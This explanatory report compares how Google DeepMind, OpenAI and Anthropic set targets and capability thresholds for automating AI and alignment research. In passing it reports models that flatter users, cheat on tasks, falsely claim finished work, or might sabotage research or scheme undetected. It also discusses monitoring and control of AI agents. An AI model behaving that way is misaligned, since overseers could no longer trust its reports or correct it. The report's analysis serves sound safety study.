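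Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up individual tasks first, such as coding experiments and creating datasets. Capabilities and safety researchers both do these tasks, so both kinds of research should speed up at roughly similar rates. If capabilities research later benefits much more than safety research, Google may have to invest more in applying AI to safety. Google DeepMind leaves the question of how to do that for later, without setting a date, because the answer depends on what future systems are good at.

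The same chapter includes the bootstrapping idea. Shah and colleagues expect that if anyone ever develops superintelligence, automated researchers may already have made human ones obsolete, and aligned AI systems would then align their successors. They also argue, as OpenAI's 2023 announcement did not, that bootstrapping works only if alignment training succeeds, because an aligned model will try its best to align the next one. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do good research, and sabotage of novel research would be hard to spot.

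The plan's most far-reaching statement is in its chapter on assumptions. Google DeepMind believes AI will ultimately have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety" for safety work to keep pace with AI's abilities. It expects the transition to be a period of elevated risk, since people will have to make decisions quickly.

Google DeepMind's researchers ultimately expect much the same division of labour as Leike, who wanted AI to do 99% or more of the tasks. But while OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher by a certain date, Google DeepMind expects that one will probably come about as models improve. It therefore has no deadline to miss, but it also hasn't committed to having an automated researcher ready by the time capabilities research speeds up.

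### Capability triggers for automated AI research

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is Google's policy on dangerous AI abilities. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 17, 2026, according to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The policy relies on Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards.

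Two of these levels concern machine-learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if developers have used it to speed up their work on AI and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating" compared with the past. It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities, with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The second level is close to OpenAI's automated AI researcher, but it has no date comparable to OpenAI's March 2028.

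Google assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It also sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a level before the next assessment. When a model crosses a threshold, Google works out how close it is to the level and plans a response. A model that reaches either ML R&D level needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google has to accept this argument before it releases the model or uses it for high-risk purposes inside the company. It can keep developing the model without a safety case, as long as it judges the security adequate.

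For the automation level, Google recommends very strong protection against theft, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more capable ones. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this standard.

The response is the same whether a model reaches a level in 2027 or 2035, which suits a company that doesn't claim to know when it will. But the acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert thresholds. "Any team" presumably means every team, although a model might replace one team years before it could replace all of them. Google may also wait until a model reaches a level to choose specific safeguards, so the policy doesn't ensure that good alignment methods will exist by then. Both levels are about the dangers of automated AI research, and no level requires Google to start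 using AI for alignment.

Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence. That is a sensible approach to measurement, but the newsletter analysis criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The only regular deadline is for reviewing the policy, which Google promises to do at least once a year.

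### Shah's case against detailed plans

Rohin Shah, the 2025 plan's first author, disputes that Google DeepMind's plan is to have AI "do our alignment homework", which people in AI safety often say is every company's plan. He did so in an online discussion some time after the plan came out, using Gemini 3 as his example of a current model.

Shah compared using AI for alignment research to hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent people he can get, including people more competent than he is. Some hires are disruptive, and others produce work that looks good only because their manager judges it poorly. He thinks these risks are more severe with AI. Even so, he said, it would be very misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

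He also pointed out that AI-driven alignment research is mainly a background assumption in the 2025 plan. He is right about the emphasis, but if AI will eventually do the vast majority of the work, the comparison is with a manager whose new staff do nearly everything, faster than the manager can follow.

One critic extended the comparison by imagining that the new employee comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times faster than anyone else, and that some of them work in the hiring department. If they are badly chosen, they will recruit more like themselves, and the mistake will spread through the organisation. The critic added that current models already flatter users, cheat on tasks and claim to have finished work they haven't.

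Shah replied that human employees do all of this too, and are just better at not getting caught. He said that a chief executive of Google already has to manage at something like that scale, and that if these were the only problems with AI-driven alignment research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. But he agreed that the behaviour of models so far offers little reassurance about scheming, because the models aren't yet very capable.

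Another participant asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah, speaking for himself and not necessarily for Google DeepMind, said he would forecast AI's abilities and risks some way into the future, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He didn't think a more detailed plan made sense for a project this large and new. In his experience, roadmaps suit research projects of up to about ten person-years. He added that startups, which also have to do something new, are usually advised not to rely on roadmaps.

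The participant cited the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, and offered to bet at ten to one that such projects had a rough list of core problems and plausible solutions from early on, even if the details changed later. Shah said that by this standard Google DeepMind does have a plan, the 2025 paper. They still disagreed about how far its methods would work. Shah thinks they could work for superintelligence, though he expects surprises, while the participant saw nothing in them strong enough for that.

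A third critic thought the "homework" plan could be avoided only if today's alignment methods keep working however capable AI becomes, or if people keep inventing new ones fast enough to stay seriously involved. Otherwise, the critic thought, AI will end up doing the homework even if nobody intended it. Shah is hopeful that today's methods will keep working, at least amplified oversight and interpretability. It looks doubtful that people could invent new methods fast enough if AI research speeds itself up, since Shah and colleagues say that people might then have very little time to react.

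Shah's view may help explain why Google DeepMind has no deadlines, though nobody in the discussion was arguing about them. If researchers look a short way ahead, fix the problems they can see and then look again, there is no endpoint to set a date for. Anthropic, by contrast, argues for setting itself public deadlines.

### The July 2026 update

Shah and Farquhar belong to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, its main group working on technical ways to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. In their July 2026 summary, the team's first major update in almost two years, they describe the field as "fully in the midgame". The team used to favour conceptual methods that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems because these seemed unlike future problems. It now does much more work on current models.

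A fairly new area called Deep Alignment is the clearest example. Its researchers work with the Gemini teams to align current models, which they think are probably similar to the future systems that will substantially accelerate AI research. They also want to prepare for short timelines, in which "near-future Gemini models directly drive recursive AI research". In that case, there would be no later generation of models to align before that research began. The phrase "near-future" is the closest the update comes to a schedule.

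None of the work areas in the update is about automating alignment research. They include monitoring and control of AI agents, interpretability, amplified oversight, alignment tests, risk assessment under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, and a theoretical programme on agents' beliefs and goals. The team does use AI for parts of the work. It has investigated agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly tell researchers how a technique has changed its behaviour, and several Deep Alignment projects have already used them. It has also built Gram, an automated auditing system based on Petri, which looks for a tendency to sabotage and then investigates the cause. This fits the 2025 plan, in which automation is a way to speed up research that people direct.

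The team also has some evidence about how well people can check AI's work. In a fact-checking study, people did much better when AI found evidence for them. But showing them more, such as the AI's reasoning and confidence, could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy. Reviewers of automated alignment research would have a harder task, since facts are usually easier to look up than research conclusions.

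### Is AI speeding up Google's research?

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, but that people remained involved.

The tasks that still need people limit how much the whole process can speed up, as in Leike's arithmetic. The findings also suggest that Google had not reached its acceleration level, which requires substantially faster progress than in the past.

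The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. In an interview published on November 29, he named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons the lab's models were getting better, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models. The newspaper also links recursive self-improvement to Google's faster release schedule.

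Both accounts could be true. AI may be contributing a great deal while progress continues at its old rate, if the remaining problems are getting harder. This is the effect of β in the growth equation. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. The pace may also have changed after Google finished its assessment.

Which of these is right matters for the acceleration level, and Google has much better data on it than anyone else. Outsiders have one partial check, the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into an approximate measure of overall ability. Shah and Farquhar report that their team worked with the research organisation Epoch AI on the method behind the index, mainly to have an indicator of whether AI progress is accelerating.

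## October 2025 to June 2026: OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher targets

OpenAI set dates again in October 2025, seventeen months after it dissolved the Superalignment team. In a livestream on October 28, the day the company announced a new corporate structure, Pachocki presented what he called internal goals. OpenAI aimed to have, by September 2026, AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a great deal of compute. It aimed to have a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025).

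Altman summarised the goals on X the next day. He wrote that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing, and called the 2028 system a "true automated AI researcher". The GPU figure suggests that OpenAI planned to run many copies of the intern at once. If each copy needed 100 chips, 200,000 chips could run 2,000 copies. But OpenAI may instead have planned to run fewer copies and have each think for much longer, since Pachocki said that it would be reasonable to use entire data centres on problems that really matter.

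Pachocki said OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called them "plausible" but added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In his summary, he said, "We may totally fail at this goal". On the livestream, neither of them said what OpenAI would do if it missed the targets.

Altman published the goals anyway because he thought their effects could be so large that the public had an interest in knowing about them. He also thought the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded", so it was more useful to name a goal, give it a date "and define what that means". Pachocki agreed that AGI no longer looked like a single moment. That is a good reason to prefer a target like OpenAI's, since people could keep arguing about whether AGI has arrived, but OpenAI has to define the target clearly enough to avoid the same problem.

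Altman and Pachocki presented the dates as targets, not forecasts, but the press did not always treat them that way. The Information called them a "very specific prediction", while The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described them as the company's first official timeline for AI research. The confusion is understandable, given how many hedges Altman and Pachocki attached to the dates.

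### How long and how open-ended a task

At the time, OpenAI had set a target month for each system but had barely defined either one. Pachocki said the researcher would be "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and that the intern would speed up human researchers. He didn't say how large a project had to be, how often the system had to succeed or who would judge the results.

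He did propose measuring progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. He put the models of October 2025 at about five hours and pointed out that they matched the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students.

In March 2026 he described the intern in similar terms. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an interview for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes him as wanting a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days". If a few days means three eight-hour days, or 24 hours, then OpenAI was aiming to increase the October figure 4.8 times in about 11 months. The implied doubling time is

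11 / log₂(24/5) ≈ 4.9 months.

At that rate, the figure would grow another 13-fold in the 18 months to March 2028, to about 310 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. Pachocki gave no such number for the automated researcher, so this only extrapolates from the intern target. The starting point is also generous, because contest problems, unlike research problems, come fully specified.

Pachocki explained the difference between the two systems most clearly on a podcast in April, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). Asked how he would know that OpenAI had built an intern, he said that an intern differs from a researcher in how long it can work mostly on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently. A researcher might be able to act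 on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment". He did not expect that in 2026, though he thought OpenAI might get there at some point. He said the company already had the pieces for the intern and mostly needed to put them together.

He later added that people who use an intern to build something bigger still have to supervise it, keep the whole project in view and recognise which parts fit.

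Pachocki also thinks that longer problems tend to be more open-ended. A mathematician with a year to solve a problem may know exactly what would count as a solution but have no clear idea of what to do on the first day. A system working on the problem would have to judge whether its partial results were leading anywhere, so the automated researcher has to be more than an intern that can work for longer. These are the kind of hard-to-check judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A system that fully met Pachocki's description would have to be good at them, or at least appear to be.

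In spring 2026, OpenAI's tools were much closer to the intern than to the automated researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that AI could finish experiments over a weekend that would once have taken Pachocki a week to code, but he still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". He regarded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a very early version of the AI researcher. On the podcast, he said that GPT-5.2 Pro had produced some minor but useful research ideas, which were "very very small" compared with what he expected later. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents was behind much of the excitement about automated research, and that it raised the question of whether agents could do similar things in science more broadly.

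### How the wording changed

Heaven's article describes a much broader system than the livestream did. OpenAI now called the AI researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. It would be a team of agents working on problems too large or complex for people, which could come from mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, business or policy. People would still set the goals. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". According to The Decoder, he thought such data centres could eventually do the work of entire companies like OpenAI or Google with only a handful of people, and he called the resulting concentration of power "in some ways unprecedented".

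The plan that Altman and Pachocki published on June 8, 2026 is more modest than the October target. It lists building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals but sets no date for it. They write only that they believe AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research, alongside its human researchers, by March 2028. They also write that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They don't say that they are revising the October target, and in September OpenAI again spoke of "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", though by then it was describing a system that would work under human supervision.

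| Version | Intern, by September 2026 | Researcher, by 2028 | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestream, October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of compute | "Fully automated"; completes larger projects on its own | A goal; the dates may be "quite wrong" |
| Altman on X, October 2025 | Runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true automated AI researcher" | A goal OpenAI may "totally fail" to meet |
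| Heaven, March 2026 | Does tasks that would take a person a few days | A team of agents for very large problems in many fields; people set the goals | A plan |
| Podcast, April 2026 | Carries out a specific technical idea | Needs much less specific instructions and works alone for longer | OpenAI is "still very much planning for" it |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI does "a significant fraction" of research alongside staff | An "internal belief" about what "may" happen |

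The words "true" and "meaningful" matter little, because they add emphasis but no way to test whether OpenAI has succeeded. Other differences could determine whether it has. If AI systems ran 40% of the company's experiments in March 2028, but people chose every question and corrected the systems every day, the June expectation would have come true. OpenAI would still have missed the October target, because the process would not be fully automated.

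Suppose instead that one system can complete a two-month project alone, but costs so much to run that OpenAI uses it only a few times a year. That would arguably meet the October target but not the June expectation, because the October wording is about what a single system can do without help and the June wording is about how much of the work AI does. The June wording therefore isn't simply a weaker version of the October one.

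"A significant fraction" is also very easy to reach on some measures. In mid-August 2026, ten weeks after the June plan, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. AI was therefore doing about 76% of the work (3.1/4.1), measured by working time. Its share of the decisions about what to study would have been far smaller, since people still set OpenAI's research priorities.

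The range of subjects also matters, because a system that was excellent at machine learning and useless at biology could satisfy the livestream's description but not Heaven's. The main change to the intern target was the addition of "a few days", which made the target easier to check. OpenAI kept that phrase in its September definition but left out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

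In 2023, OpenAI aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, and Leike left automating ordinary machine-learning work to others. The 2025 target is a general AI researcher that could work on alignment among other things. On the livestream, Pachocki asked how AI systems that speed up AI development could also "empower research like alignment".

To meet its 2023 goal, OpenAI had to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027, and building an excellent AI researcher would not have been enough. It could meet the March 2028 target, however, with a system that makes models more capable and contributes nothing to alignment.

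OpenAI's case for the general system starts from the belief that, within a few years, AI doing AI research will largely determine the pace of progress. Altman and Pachocki also argue that alignment is a hard research problem, so people will need AI systems working alongside them to make "sufficient progress" on it. On the podcast, Pachocki said he felt a lot of urgency to use better models to speed up AI research, "especially AI alignment". He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but doesn't prioritise this because of the urgency it feels about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research, which he treats as two parts of the same effort.

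If AI is about to set the pace of research, alignment researchers working without it would fall behind, so the argument has some force. But OpenAI is helping to make that premise true, because building an automated AI researcher speeds up capabilities and so creates some of the need for faster alignment research. The argument also supports giving alignment researchers good AI tools, which is a different goal from having a fully automated general researcher by a certain month. OpenAI could answer that the skills overlap too much to build one without the other, and that its competitors would build the general system anyway. The first answer is fairly convincing for coding and running experiments, but less so for interpreting ambiguous safety tests.

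Critics can fairly call the March 2028 goal a capabilities milestone. Altman said on the livestream that the September 2026 goal gave OpenAI "a realistic shot at a tremendously important step forward in capability". By mid-2026, The Information was presenting both goals as steps towards recursive self-improvement. It also explained that companies have a competitive motive, because many researchers believe the first to get there will pull so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. OpenAI would have this reason to build an AI researcher even if alignment were already solved.

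In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk for the research programme MATS, Lermen (2026) argues that automating AI research could lead to an irreversible alignment failure. Human oversight would break down as automated work grew, while gains in capability would lead to further gains. Lermen also expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment. In an accompanying preprint, Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when this automation would happen.

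Pachocki's description of the intern gives some support to the worry about uneven gains. An intern works on specific ideas that people bring to it, so its contribution to alignment depends on how many of those ideas are about alignment and how much computing time they get. The same would be true of a more independent researcher, as long as people set its goals. The 2023 plan assigned the system to alignment in advance, but under the new plan OpenAI has to keep choosing to use the system for alignment despite commercial reasons to use it for something else.

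### No reserved compute and no date for alignment

On the livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres and related infrastructure, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and hoped eventually to add a gigawatt a week. Nobody said how much of this would go to alignment research, or mentioned OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to alignment. The June plan doesn't mention either.

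OpenAI's nonprofit foundation announced a $25 billion commitment covering health and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, described resilience as broader than AI safety. One of his examples was responding rapidly if somebody used another company's model to create a pathogen. Work like this could limit the damage from a dangerous AI system, but it mostly prepares society, and the commitment doesn't reserve any compute for aligning OpenAI's own models.

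Pachocki did describe one protected budget on the podcast. OpenAI sets aside "a large chunk" of its compute for its most scalable methods, the ones it thinks do most to improve general model intelligence, even when the chips could speed up many smaller projects. Otherwise, it might spread them too thinly and neglect what matters most. Much the same reasoning would justify a protected budget for alignment. Outsiders can't tell how much of the protected compute helps alignment indirectly, but some may, since Pachocki considers alignment a core part of OpenAI's research and says the company designs its reasoning models with it in mind.

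Alignment has no deadline either. On the livestream, Pachocki called value alignment the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence and said it was "definitely not solved yet". He was most excited about a tool called chain-of-thought faithfulness, which means keeping a model's written reasoning an accurate guide to what it is doing. OpenAI tries to do this by not rewarding or punishing the reasoning during training, so that the model is less likely to learn to make it look good. He warned that the method was "somewhat fragile". For example, if ChatGPT always showed users its full reasoning, OpenAI would eventually come under pressure to train that reasoning to be polite and harmless, which would make it less informative.

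Pachocki was more hopeful about alignment by the spring, according to a fuller transcript of the podcast, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He now thought researchers could make concrete technical progress on it. But he also expected highly capable models sooner than before, and said the industry had to be prepared to make trade-offs and possibly slow down, depending on what it observed. The June plan likewise supports an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown so that safety and alignment "can keep pace". The plan doesn't say what evidence would show that they had fallen behind, or whether OpenAI would delay its March 2028 target if they had.

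## February to December 2026: Anthropic's dated safety goals and undated alignment automation

Anthropic sets public dates for much of its safety work, though not for automating alignment research. The dates are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 along with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap, report whether it has met its goals, and set new goals when it meets them.

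The new policy also dropped Anthropic's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says it can't promise that alone, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans, including the roadmap, from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

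### Public deadlines as a "forcing function"

Many of the roadmap's goals require cooperation between departments, and Anthropic argues that publishing the goals is a "forcing function" that makes this cooperation more likely. Safety work can conflict with commercial priorities, and a security team that needs another team's engineers for a month has a stronger case if the company has already publicly announced when the work will be done. Anthropic also hopes other developers will publish similar goals.

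Its evidence is the earlier policy, which it credits with getting stronger protections against theft and misuse ready. But that policy used binding capability triggers, so the roadmap's nonbinding goals may create less pressure.

Rohin Shah objected to roadmaps on the grounds that nobody can plan a large, new research project in much detail. Anthropic's argument mostly avoids this objection because it is about getting departments to cooperate, not predicting discoveries. The argument should therefore apply better to areas where people already know what needs doing, such as much of computer security, than to alignment, where they are still arguing about what to aim for.

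The table lists the roadmap's goals since February, with their outcomes as Anthropic had reported them by its update of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as done April 2, with two projects |
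| Moonshot: list what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | May 15, 2026, moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot: prototype a check that outputs come from a particular model | September 30, 2026 | Done |
| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as done July 8 |
| Alignment: "Upholding Claude's Constitution" | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, with one part less extensive than planned |
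| Internal red-teaming that matches or beats the bug bounties | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Fully automated investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open |
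| Security: "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | Open; widened in October to cover data centres and platform security |

Anthropic has met most of the dates that have passed, at least roughly. Red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in that goal because it was a research problem, but met it almost three months early. Its automated system did in 24 to 48 hours what had taken weeks or months in the bug bounties.

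On May 5, ten days before the first deadline for the secure research environment, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted the same people to work on the wider security upgrade. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out, and choosing more urgent security work doesn't break that rule. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed its priorities or the project was already running late. Anthropic also said in May that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon.

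The other moonshot project checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without this check, an attacker who secretly altered a model could sabotage any work that depended on it, including alignment research. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

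Several of the dated goals involve automating safety work. Anthropic has automated red-teaming, wants AI to investigate attacks with little or no human help, and plans to have AI search records of its development work for threats from human and AI insiders. That monitoring would help people supervise automated alignment researchers. But the roadmap includes no goal to build such a researcher, or to establish by some date how far people can trust one.

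### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

The roadmap's one alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public description of how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic wanted to keep the published version current, check a sample of its training data for conflicts with it, and test whether Claude's behaviour followed it. It also planned to use interpretability in those tests and try them on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

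The first revision came in July. Anthropic had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time, since months may pass between rewriting the document and deploying such a model.

On October 19, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the Constitution up to date, and interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely.

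Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, but this one was designed to find serious conflicts that Claude could detect, so its results provide little evidence about problems Claude would miss. It is not obvious that Anthropic should drop the incomplete testing of the alignment arguments, because those arguments are part of its case that its models are safe.

Anthropic said it would spend more time considering "which goals are most effective for alignment" and publish its thinking later, but gave no date. It kept only the 90-day rule for publishing the Constitution. The same update added new goals for both security and policy but left alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas, without a dated goal.

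### A forecast of automated research by early 2027

The same roadmap contains a forecast that makes the gap more awkward. Anthropic considers it plausible, "as soon as early 2027", that its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. This is a forecast date, and a cautious one. Anthropic gives no probability and no latest date, so the forecast wouldn't be wrong if 2027 passed without any such system. (Amodei's own forecasts for powerful AI are a separate matter.)

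Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by that point. The January 2027 dates fit this expectation fairly well, but the security upgrade isn't due until July. That gap matters because a model that could automate AI research would be very valuable to steal. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer with such a model be able to withstand attackers backed by a major state, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

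Its list of things to have done by then also includes "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic kept that line when it retired the goal. It may well continue the audits, but has no dated goal for improving them before the systems in its forecast might arrive.

Anthropic plans to publish proposals for governments on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, because it thinks automated AI research could move faster than safety measures. It can also meet the deadline by publicly explaining why it decided not to make a proposal.

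### How Anthropic tests for the threshold

The Responsible Scaling Policy turns the forecast into a capability trigger. Since July 2026, Anthropic has counted the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if either of two conditions holds:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means no more than five times the cost of the people.
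2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. It compares the current rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

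Doubling the rate is a bigger change than it may sound. If models normally gain a factor *g* in effective computing power each year, then at double the rate they gain

*g* × *g* = *g*².

Anthropic's example is a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. An earlier version of the policy could have been read as referring to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic corrected it in April.

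These conditions are more exact than Google's phrase "substantially accelerating", although Anthropic still has to estimate what would have happened without AI. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its previous policy's threshold for automating entry-level research. But it admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

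METR (2026), an outside organisation that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore could not distinguish employees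 who thought the chance was 40% from those who thought it was close to zero, and a 40% chance would hardly support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that the survey would help to rule the threshold "out or in", and that a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own experiments on programmers had already made it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

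The more basic objection is that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone. METR describes a company where AI does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people decide only the overall direction. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace the whole staff, so the survey is relevant to Anthropic's first condition, but much less so to the second.

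METR was reassured mainly by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and Opus 4.6's months in public use without any credible account of it automating an important field. A company deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have evidence from public use. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that already existed by then. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

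METR recommended a bigger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1%", and earlier indicators of progress such as algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses the need for earlier indicators. It proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures from inside the company.

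Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is still mostly optional. The company's policy requires it only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, which again covered automated AI research. He thought it should at least do so next time.

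### April 2026: nine copies of Claude on one problem

Anthropic has set no target date for automating alignment research, so the best guide to its progress is what it has automated so far. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes its first large experiment, from April. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on OpenAI's paper about that problem, also co-wrote the full report on Anthropic's experiment. Leike now leads a team at Anthropic that is trying to align an automated alignment researcher.

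Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* used a weak teacher with about half a billion parameters and a stronger student with about four billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is close to reward modelling, where OpenAI's methods had done worst. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code and ran experiments in separate computing environments, and shared their findings on a forum. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server and receive a score.

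The score was again the performance gap recovered, which normally runs from 0 to 1. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

Giving each agent a different and rather vague starting point helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Making them follow a fixed procedure of planning, coding and testing lowered their performance. When they could choose their own procedure, they tended to run a small experiment first and start a long one only if it worked.

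One of the better methods, which scored 0.78, tries to correct the teacher's mistakes. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own initial opinion, using Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | teacher picks A) = P(teacher picks A | A is better) × P(A is better) / P(teacher picks A).

Suppose the strong model initially gives answer A a 20% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time on such examples, picks A. The combined probability is 0.14/0.38, or about 37%, so the method still favours B. The student trains on these corrected labels, its improved estimates replace the initial ones, and the procedure runs again. But if the strong model's initial estimate is 50%, the combined probability is the teacher's 70%, and the method corrects nothing.

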